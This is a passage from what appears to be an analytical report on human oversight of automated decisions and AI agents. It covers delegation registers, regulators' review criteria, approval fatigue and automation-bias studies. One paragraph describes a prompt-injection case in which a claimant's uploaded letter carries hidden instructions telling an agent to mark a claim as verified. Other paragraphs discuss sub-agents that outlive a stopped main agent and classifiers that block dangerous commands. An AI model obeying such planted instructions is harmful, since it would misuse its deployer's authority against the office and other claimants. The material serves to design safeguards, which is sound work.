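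The European Data Protection Board notes that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has given a final ruling. The fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, according to PPC Land, against a legal maximum of 4%. It is the authority's fourth fine against Uber, which is also contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024.

### Agents that use tools and pass on tasks

Uber's software could do only what its programmers had specified in advance. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so its deployer may not know beforehand what actions a task will involve. Suppose a caseworker asks an agent to clear the backlog of incomplete benefit claims. The caseworker may have wanted the agent only to write to claimants, but it might also search tax records and have a second agent close the claims of people who don't reply.

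*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how to control what agents may do. It traces authority from the person who makes a request, through the deployer, the main agent and any sub-agents, to the tool that carries out the action. In a well-designed system, authority narrows at each hand-off. If a caseworker isn't allowed to close claims, the agent shouldn't be either, and a sub-agent that drafts letters doesn't need access to payments.

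The system also has to check authority each time an agent uses a tool. A valid login establishes which agent is calling, but not whether the caseworker's request covers the action. Without that check, outsiders can use the agent's powers. For example, a claimant could upload a letter containing hidden instructions to mark the claim as verified, and an agent that followed them would be using the office's authority on the claimant's behalf. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Surapani and colleagues conclude that few documented deployments can reliably trace every consequential action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let people contest it afterwards. They also consider limiting the combined effect of many individually permitted actions an unsolved problem.

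A *scoped permission* specifies the records, actions and amounts it covers. Holmström recommends separating permission to read from permission to write, and capping the possible damage by money, type of customer and type of record. The benefit office might let its agent read incomplete claims and send up to 50 letters a day, but not change a claim's status. If the agent misstates a deadline, the daily cap means 50 people get the wrong date before anyone can notice, instead of 3,000.

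The permission should expire when the task ends or on a fixed date, whichever comes first. Otherwise the agent may still have access to tax records long after the backlog is cleared. Material changes should also require new approval. Holmström's list of such changes includes a new model, prompt, data source or connection to another system. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or surroundings changed.

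Switching off the main agent in the middle of a task may leave its sub-agents running with their own access, so withdrawing permission has to reach every sub-agent and cancel any queued actions. It also has to leave staff a list of what the agents finished, what they left half done and whom they contacted. Suppose a manager stops the agent after it has warned 140 claimants that their claims will close, and a sub-agent has closed 60 of them. Staff would need that list to reopen the 60 claims and write to all 140 people.

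Irreversible steps need a person's approval beforehand. The assessor should judge reversibility by the effect on the affected person, because a caseworker can reopen a closed claim with one click but can't cancel an eviction notice the claimant received in the meantime. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential. It is safer for the deployer to list those actions in advance and have separate software block them until a person approves.

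### Approval fatigue

Approval protects people only if the approver reads the request. The best figures on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which by default used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an early figure that users approved 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a figure of 97%.

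An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests probably concern safe, routine commands. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is better evidence because the right response was always to refuse. Hyrax reports that the human testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its performance did not decline during the session.

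In August 2026 Anthropic cited its safety data when it made automated checking the default on several of its plans. The company has a commercial interest in data that support this change, because agents get more done when they don't wait for approval. An assessor would also want to know how many safe commands the classifier blocked. The testers were checking computer commands, so caseworkers deciding about someone's rent may not have the same catch rate. Experiments on automation bias give more direct evidence about decisions like theirs.

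Users are much more willing to object to a plan than to a single step. Hyrax reports that they reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Users may reject some plans out of preference rather than because the plans are wrong, but the rejections suggest that people pay more attention when they can see the whole task. A deployer could reasonably ask for fewer approvals and include more information in each request. When a plan involves decisions about people, someone also has to review each decision, because a plan to close 60 claims may be sensible overall but wrong about three of the claimants.

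Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among the most experienced, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about 9%. This kind of supervision may suit a programmer who is watching the screen and can undo a change, but it does little for a claimant if the caseworker interrupts after the agent has closed the claim.

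### The delegation register

A *delegation register* records the authority a deployer has given its systems, with one entry for each act that affects people. Holmström proposes a similar internal document for AI agents, a "delegation contract", which covers permitted and prohibited actions, reasons to refer a case to a person, and how to withdraw authority. The version below works for any automated system and adds fields for the system's authority in practice, what happens if nobody acts, and harm that a reversal can't undo.

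The assessor should fill in the "authority in practice" field from logs, because managers often describe the process as they designed it. The example entry covers pausing a housing-benefit payment and includes limits the office could adopt to close the gaps in its fraud check.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Act and people affected | Pausing a payment; 600 claimants a month and their households |
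| Authority on paper | Software flags the claim and a caseworker decides |
| Authority in practice | Software pauses the payment; a caseworker opens the file a median of four days later |
| If nobody acts | Payment resumes after five working days |
| System and settings | March version of the fraud model; threshold of 80, which only the fraud manager can change |
| Data and tools | Reads claims, tax records and tenancy records; writes only to payment status |
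| Permitted actions | Pause one month's payment |
| Prohibited actions | Refuse or close a claim; pause a second payment |
| Limit on volume | 40 pauses a day, after which the software stops and alerts the duty manager |
| Passing on tasks | Not allowed |
| Approval beforehand | A caseworker must approve any pause if rent is due within 14 days |
| Referral to a person | Conflicting records, or any mention of eviction or illness |
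| Reversal | Any caseworker, on the same day; late fees and eviction notices may remain |
| Withdrawal of permission | Duty manager, at any hour; caseworkers then check all the paused claims, starting with the earliest rent date |
| Accountable person | Head of benefits |
| Expiry | 31 March, or earlier if the model, data or threshold changes |
| Evidence | Log of each score, pause, file opening and release, with times and names |

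## Where and how a person reviews a decision

The benefit office's register requires a caseworker to approve any pause in payment if the claimant's rent is due within 14 days, but it doesn't specify what the caseworker will see, how long they will have, or what they can do other than click "approve". If the office gets these wrong, claimants will lose payments just as before, even though a caseworker approved the pause.

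Four official texts set out what a proper review needs. Two of them cover review before a decision takes effect, which determines whether the decision is solely automated. One is the ICO's draft guidance on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November, lists as forthcoming. The other is *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which consulted on a draft in March 2025. The draft groups its advice under four headings: human, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final version of 23 July also has four parts and calls for deployers to monitor override rates.

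The third text, Colorado's act, defines "meaningful human review" for people who request a review after an adverse outcome. The fourth, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, will require companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them.

| | ICO draft | Dutch draft | Colorado's act | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before the decision applies to the person | Before the final decision, possibly at several points | After an adverse outcome, where commercially reasonable | While the system is in use |
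| Which cases | Every significant decision | Every decision that the deployer wants to keep outside Article 22 of the GDPR | Those in which the person asks | No set share |
| Evidence | The relevant data and factors | Also facts that the algorithm lacks | Relevant, available primary evidence | Enough to interpret the output correctly |
| Knowledge of the system | Its logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How it reaches a result and when it is likely to be wrong | Its intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors | Its capacities and limitations, and the risk of automation bias |
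| Power | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Power to overrule the output without fear of punishment | Power to approve, modify or override, without defaulting to the output | Power to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system |
| Minimum time | None | None | None | None |

### Which cases reach a person

Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer has to meet the criteria for every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. If the benefit office examines 30 of its 600 monthly pauses, the other 570 are still solely automated.

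Spot checks can still help improve the system. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs to see whether the system needs redesigning. The 30 checks might show that the model flags people who have recently moved house. The office could then retrain the model, but that wouldn't help claimants whose payments it had already stopped. Article 14 allows for both kinds of oversight and doesn't require a person to open each file, so a deployer could comply with it and still make decisions that count as solely automated under the GDPR.

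The ICO found a less obvious version of the same gap in recruitment. It spoke to more than 30 employers (A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*) between March 2025 and January 2026 (Chambers, *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*). Most thought their software only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers looked at candidates' "fit" scores on a dashboard and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that employers were in practice making solely automated decisions (*Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the resulting report).

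In the chapter's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can also read the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. The manager therefore gives human review to candidates who do well but not to those who most need someone to notice a mistake.

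The chapter reports that the ICO "frequently saw evidence" that managers were unlikely to look at low scorers. It doesn't count the employers who worked this way, and the 30-odd employers who talked to the regulator are not a random sample. In a survey the chapter cites by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely.

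Employers have much the same choice as the bank. They can review every candidate properly, like the recruiter in the ICO's contrasting example who goes through all the scores, answers and CVs before deciding, or they can accept that the rejections are automated and provide the legal safeguards. For a red candidate, the second option may well be better than a cursory review, which lets the employer claim that a person decided and leave out the safeguards.

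The ICO also wants the review to happen before the deployer applies the decision to anyone, while the reviewer can still change it. Much earlier work, such as psychologists helping to design an employer's scoring model, doesn't count, and neither does merely typing in the data. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens adds that a person contributes less when they only check a finished output, because the decision has more or less been made by then. It gives the example of an algorithm that labels a pupil a "slacker". A teacher who receives only the label can do no more than agree or object, and would need the attendance and homework records to reach their own conclusion.

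### What the reviewer sees, and in what order

Reviewers are most useful when they know something the software doesn't. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives examples such as a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary sum look suspiciously large, an address field left empty because the person's address is protected, and a warehouse worker who clocks in late after a dentist's appointment. A reviewer can easily make sense of these if the screen shows the original document or the reviewer can phone someone. The regulator warns that if reviewers can't consider anything beyond the algorithm's own data, the decision may still count as solely automated.

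The ICO seems more lenient here. In an example from its draft, a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO treats this as a decision with meaningful human involvement. But a manager who looks only at clocking-in times won't learn why the employee was late, such as for a dentist appointment. The ICO's own criteria include considering the relevant data, which for a disciplinary warning ought to include the employee's explanation.

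More data doesn't always help a reviewer. An algorithm may use thousands of data points, far too many for a caseworker to take in, and a risk score of 0.5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what it is based on or how other people score. Colorado's definition is a sensible guide to what the screen should explain: what the output is for, its material limitations, what kinds of data went in, and the main factors behind it. The deployer doesn't have to reveal source code or other trade secrets. At the benefit office, two sentences might be enough: "This claim was flagged mainly because its address differs from the one on the tax record. The flag is unreliable for people who moved in the last three months."

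The order matters because people tend to hold on to whatever they see first, an effect psychologists call *anchoring*. A caseworker who first sees "potential fraudster" in red will read the bank statements with that in mind. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends more neutral presentation. It also suggests having reviewers make some decisions before the algorithm produces its result, then comparing the two, a technique known as *cognitive forcing*. The benefit office could show the caseworker the claim and documents, ask for a provisional view, and then reveal the score. This takes longer because the caseworker works through the file without help, so the office might do it only for a sample of claims.

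If the queue contains only flagged claims, caseworkers will know that each one is under suspicion even when the score is hidden. The Dutch draft addresses this too, by mixing in randomly chosen people whom the algorithm did not select. If the office added 60 unflagged claims to the 600 flagged ones, caseworkers could no longer assume that each file had something wrong with it. This would increase the work by 10% and subject 60 claimants to some unnecessary scrutiny, but the office can limit the burden on them by paying them as usual during the check.

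### How long the reviewer has

None of the four texts sets a minimum time. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explains that no single figure would suit every kind of decision, but warns that daily quotas and commercial targets can leave reviewers too little time. An assessor can start with a simple calculation:

minutes per case = reviewer hours × 60 ÷ cases

Suppose the benefit office has four caseworkers who each have 30 hours a month for paused payments after phone calls, meetings and leave. Together they have 120 hours for 600 cases, or 12 minutes per case. If two of them are ill all month, that falls to six minutes.

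The assessor then needs to know how long a proper review takes. The Dutch draft suggests going through the review several times with the people who do it, using invented cases if necessary. If a caseworker needs 25 minutes to read the documents and telephone the claimant, 600 cases require 250 hours. If the office has 120 hours, it can properly review 288 of them. It can find more staff, or it can raise the fraud threshold so that the software flags fewer claims. If it does neither, the caseworkers will have to find their own ways to save time, probably by trusting the score.

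The calculation can also show that a review cannot have taken place. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, in an average of 1.2 seconds each (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*). Software checked whether the treatment matched the diagnosis and passed mismatches to a doctor to sign off. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to submit 50 refusals at once.

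At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. The formula gives 100 hours × 60 ÷ 300,000 cases = 0.02 minutes per case. Nobody can open a patient's file in that time. Spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours, which is the full-time work of about 30 doctors for the two months.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for certain routine procedures, and that checking claims after treatment doesn't deny anyone care. Both points may be true, but the doctors would still have just as little time to review each claim, and a patient may still have to pay the bill if the insurer refuses the claim. Cigna could better argue that a mismatch between two codes needs no medical judgement, but then the doctor's signature would add nothing, and the insurer should describe the refusals as automated.

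A comfortable average proves much less than an impossible one. Imagine that the manager in the ICO's case study has 20 hours for 400 applications, an average of three minutes each, and spends them like this:

| Colour | Candidates | Time on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 60 | 15 minutes | 15 hours |
| Amber | 100 | 2 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Red | 240 | 25 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |

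Three minutes might be defensible for a short application form, but more than half the candidates got 25 seconds. The assessor should therefore ask for the time spent on each file, broken down by score and by outcome. These figures may still overstate review time, because a file can stay open while the manager is away.

### What the reviewer may change

The power to overrule a system is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to exercise it. In one of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' examples, monitoring software emails a manager to report that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees that the alert concerns the wrong person, but has never been told how to correct the record. The regulator also warns about screens that offer only "yes" or "no" where staff could previously tailor a solution to the person. A caseworker who doubts a claim might want to pay half of it, or keep paying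 while the claimant looks for a missing tenancy agreement, but can do neither if the software was designed with only "pause" and "release" buttons.

Staff may also be afraid to use their power. The Dutch draft describes Poland's public employment offices, where an algorithm sorted unemployed people into profiles. Staff could correct a profile, but according to their handbook, the system recorded every change. In research the regulator cites, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska (2022) report that a trainer had warned staff not to make corrections "because the Ministry will check it". Staff rarely made them. An assessor who read only the handbook's rules on corrections would have concluded that staff had the authority they needed.

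Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to sort out such failures. They argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if four conditions hold:

1. Causal power: the person can actually change what the system does or what follows from it.
2. Epistemic access: the person can find out what they need to know about the system and the situation.
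3. Self-control: the person is able to act on their own judgement, which exhaustion or distraction may prevent.
4. Fitting intentions: the person wants to achieve what the oversight is for.

The manager with the misdirected alert had the second condition but lacked the first. A caseworker on the 90th file of the day may have the first two and lack the third. The official criteria mostly concern power and knowledge. Gaube and colleagues, who draw on this work, also focus on these two, saying that a person needs the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. An assessor who checks only power and knowledge will miss reviewers who know that an output is wrong and could change it, but don't.

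Intentions are the hardest of the four to assess, because they often come from the employer. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the hypothetical example of a company that handles claims for insurers and tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. Those reviewers could be well informed, alert and fully authorised, and still work against the people whose claims they review. Bonuses and targets can have the same effect without any instruction, so an assessor should read the reviewers' appraisal forms as well as their job descriptions.

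Colorado has tried to write some of this into law. The act itself requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the draft of 11 August, went a good deal further:

- The reviewer should be someone other than the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate, whenever feasible.
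- The more serious the outcome, the better the reviewer has to understand the subject.
- Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation.
- Automated decision-making technology may not assist in the review.

The last rule would stop a lender from using one model to answer a complaint about another, but its reach is limited because the act's exemption for summarising and translating tools still applies. Crenshaw objected that the review rule in the October revision was still more prescriptive than the act, which the Chamber of Commerce reads as requiring only a trained person with authority to override. That reading leaves out the act's requirements that the reviewer consider primary evidence and not default to the output.

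Reviewers need protection from retaliation, but their work still needs to be checked. The Dutch regulator wants deployers to monitor the quality of reviews without punishing people for honest mistakes, and it acknowledges that monitoring can make staff less willing to question an algorithm. In the Polish offices, staff had to account for correcting the system but apparently not for leaving an error in place. An employer can remove some of the pressure to agree with the system by checking a sample of the decisions where staff accepted its output as well as a sample of those where they overrode it.

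### What the reviewer records

A court may disregard human reviewers if the deployer can't show what they did. In one of three rulings on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that employees on a specialist risk team had investigated and made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' part was much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and it did not appear that anyone had spoken to the drivers before deciding.

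The employees may have studied each file carefully, but Uber needed evidence that they had. The court could therefore rule against Uber without finding that the employees were careless. The ruling came more than three years before the 2026 fine for automated suspensions, so other deployers had fair warning that naming a team is not enough.

The ICO's draft tells deployers to keep a record of how a person was involved in each decision, and Colorado's act requires them to keep the records that demonstrate compliance for at least three years. The benefit office's register already provides for a log of names and times. For each paused payment, the office could add:

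- what training the caseworker had completed
- which documents they read, and for how long
- whether they contacted the claimant
- their provisional view, if they gave one before seeing the score
- what they decided and why

The software can record the times and documents automatically, which is more reliable than asking a busy caseworker to remember them. The caseworker has to give the reasons, and these should refer to something in the file, because "agree with score" could apply to any claim.

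Colorado's August draft treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful. This has the same weakness as Wagner's seventh criterion, since a reversal doesn't show how carefully the reviewer looked. The log is a better guide, provided that the office asks caseworkers for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the software. If they have to explain only their disagreements, agreeing will always be quicker.

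## Whether reviewers catch the system's errors

The benefit office's log can't show whether a caseworker would have noticed an error by the software, even if it records that the caseworker spent eleven minutes on the file, read the tenancy agreement and gave a reason for agreeing with the software. Finding out requires testing reviewers with outputs known to be wrong. Researchers have done this mostly with doctors, because medical cases often have a known right answer, and the results are rather discouraging.

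### What deployers assume

In its 2025 paper on oversight, the EDPS lists twelve common assumptions that it considers mistaken. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand an unusual case to a person. Others concern the people overseeing it, such as the belief that they know what to do and are able and willing to do it. The rest concern how the two interact, such as the beliefs that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that explanations improve oversight, and that a person and a machine together do better than either alone.

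One of the paper's examples is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended unsuitable cancer treatments. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. Another is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with what welfare claimants had reported and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Several things went wrong in both cases, so neither can be used to estimate how often a reviewer with enough time and authority would catch an error.

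Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals for a reviewer. The easiest is to take over when the system fails. A harder one is to spot and correct wrong outputs. The hardest, which they call *synergy*, is to do that while leaving correct outputs unchanged, so well that the person and system together outperform either one alone.

### When overrides make things worse

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviewed 41 official documents, including 23 laws and bills. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some gave officials discretion to depart from the algorithm, and some required oversight to be "meaningful". Green concluded that the evidence supported none of these approaches.

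Part of that evidence came from experiments on risk scores that Green had run with Chen. Algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions, but the participants judged its accuracy poorly and were typically wrong about when to depart from it. They also showed racial bias in how they used it. Green and Chen later found that a risk score leads people, without their realising it, to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. A caseworker could therefore override a fraud score occasionally and still give fraud the most weight in every case.

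*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

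In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together 69%. The AI also scored 73% at classifying pictures of birds, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Results varied widely between experiments, and most came from laboratory tasks, so the averages don't predict what will happen in any particular office.

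Some arithmetic explains how a conscientious reviewer can do harm. For a yes-or-no decision, review reduces the total number of errors only if:

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × false-override rate

The bank's reviewers in the first example had a catch rate of 40% and a false-override rate of about 2.2%. If those rates stayed the same while the system improved, 1,000 applications would turn out like this:

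| Wrong outputs before review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| 50 | 20 | 21 | 51 |
| 10 | 4 | 22 | 28 |

If the system's error rate were 1%, the same reviewers would nearly triple the number of errors. They would break even at an error rate of about 5%. But the formula gives all errors equal weight. If a wrongful refusal does far more damage than a wrongful approval, the bank might have people review only the refusals and accept a few extra bad loans.

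### Experts with wrong advice

Experience protects reviewers only a little against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
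|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show how far deference can go under conditions that encourage it, but not how often it happens in a clinic, where the product would be real and its error rate presumably well below 30%. An older study in *Black Box Warning* found less deference. When software wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat from a heart trace, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

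Language models can produce the same deference. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. After 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically, the doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9%. The others got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The model is now old, but that matters little because the researchers planted the errors. The trial is limited more by its lack of a group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better on their own.

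In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI system's answers with cited sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they began with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. They did so in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the citations themselves, so some may have rated a citation more favorably because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, reviewers have reason to be wary of wrong outputs that come with plausible sources.

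The most reassuring result comes from a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists' accuracy got worse with AI in only 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6%), and they adopted the model's error in 12 (0.2%). These rates are low largely because the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so a deployer who quotes only the 0.2% is mostly reporting the model's accuracy. A more useful figure for judging the pathologists is the share of the model's errors they adopted, which was 10% (12 of 120).

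### Whether oversight prevents discrimination

Loan and job decisions can seldom be checked against a right answer, as a diagnosis can be against a biopsy. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre addressed this by using a game, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). In the game, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" model ignored gender and nationality, while a "generic" model used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

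Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose employees or borrowers from 12 pairs of these people. About a third decided alone, a third got advice from the fair system, and a third got advice from the generic system. Their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

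The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without either system, they had tended to favour women. With the generic system they favoured men, and it also influenced them against Italians. The fair system removed the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality.

This happened even though the professionals didn't follow the advice much. When one applicant's grade was clearly better, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They would have earned more by always following the system. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as distrust of algorithms rather than automation bias. But a slight influence on many decisions was enough to reverse the gender gap. An assessor who saw the professionals reject the system's choice almost half the time would probably have concluded that they were reviewing independently.

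In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 people, participants said they represented their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The stakes in the game were a few euros, so its results can't show how the same people would treat a real applicant.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Reviewers miss errors partly because of anchoring and partly because their attention is limited. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review attributed over-reliance to how people allocate limited attention, and found that they skip independent checks most often under mental load.

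*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to check. A caseworker can compare a date of birth with a passport in seconds, but has no document to compare with a fraud score of 83. The review also reports that junior staff agree with wrong outputs more often.

The EDPS points out that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. After 200 correct flags, a caseworker has good reason to expect the next one to be correct too. This is a problem for deployers, because improving the software gives reviewers less practice at finding its mistakes.

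Fear of blame also discourages reviewers from overriding a system, as in the Polish employment offices. The EDPS notes that they may hesitate in case the system later proves right. At the benefit office, a caseworker who releases a payment to a fraudster has personally rejected a warning, while one who wrongly leaves a payment paused can say that the software recommended it.

People distrust algorithms selectively, so their distrust doesn't ensure that they catch errors. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed the generic system more often when its preferences matched their own. Such reviewers will let through errors they find plausible and overturn correct outputs they find surprising, which lowers the catch rate and raises the false-override rate.

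### Which remedies work

The EDPS, like the Dutch regulator, suggests asking reviewers for their own view before they see the system's output. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this order in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors with ordinary reference tools scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher than those who gave their own first.

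The trial doesn't settle whether judging first helps people catch errors, because the researchers didn't plant any. The AI alone had the highest average score, so the doctors had more to lose by ignoring it than by following it. In a more relevant study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians answered first, and they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the system contradicted it with a wrong one. Judging first may reduce anchoring, but it doesn't prevent it. It also leaves a record of who changed their mind and in which direction.

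Airport security has a well-developed method of testing reviewers with seeded cases, called Threat Image Projection. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells the screener whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping reviewers alert, but gives no figures for how much it helps. The technique is more clearly useful for measuring how often reviewers catch errors, though this requires a fair number of cases. If caseworkers catch 8 of 20 seeded errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. If they catch 80 of 200, the range narrows to between 33% and 47%. The seeded errors also have to resemble real ones, or caseworkers will learn to spot the fakes.

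**Rotation and second reviewers.** The EDPS paper cites a proposal to rotate overseers to keep them impartial, but it cites no trial of whether rotation affects how many errors they catch. Shorter sessions seem more promising, because people in Anthropic's test blocked far fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. A second reviewer could help more. Two people who each catch 40% of errors would together catch 64% if their misses were independent, but fewer if they tended to miss the same errors. Their misses are more likely to be independent if neither sees the other's decisions. If the second reviewer only checks the first one's work, the same score may anchor them both.

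**Training.** The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to verify. However, the EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training became less prone to automation bias. Caseworkers' training should therefore include files that the software got wrong.

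**Explanations can backfire.** In a 2021 experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants with help from machine recommendations. Their accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two other medical studies. In one, visual explanations failed to undo the harm from biased recommendations. In the other, explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

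However, the EDPS also cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues which suggests that well-designed explanations can reduce over-reliance, particularly on difficult tasks. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no significant difference on average. The results may be mixed because some explanations give the reviewer something to check and others only sound convincing. For example, a caseworker who is told "The address differs from the one on the tax record" can check the tax record, but one who is told "The claim shows a pattern associated with fraud" has nothing specific to check.

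**Confidence scores.** Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant average effect for confidence scores either, but a more recent trial found a benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

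The rating in this trial came from three other language models, so it was closer to a second opinion than to the system's own confidence, which may be why it worked. But if all the models made the same mistake, a wrong recommendation would get a green light. The physicians also saw the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

### When a weak reviewer is worse than none

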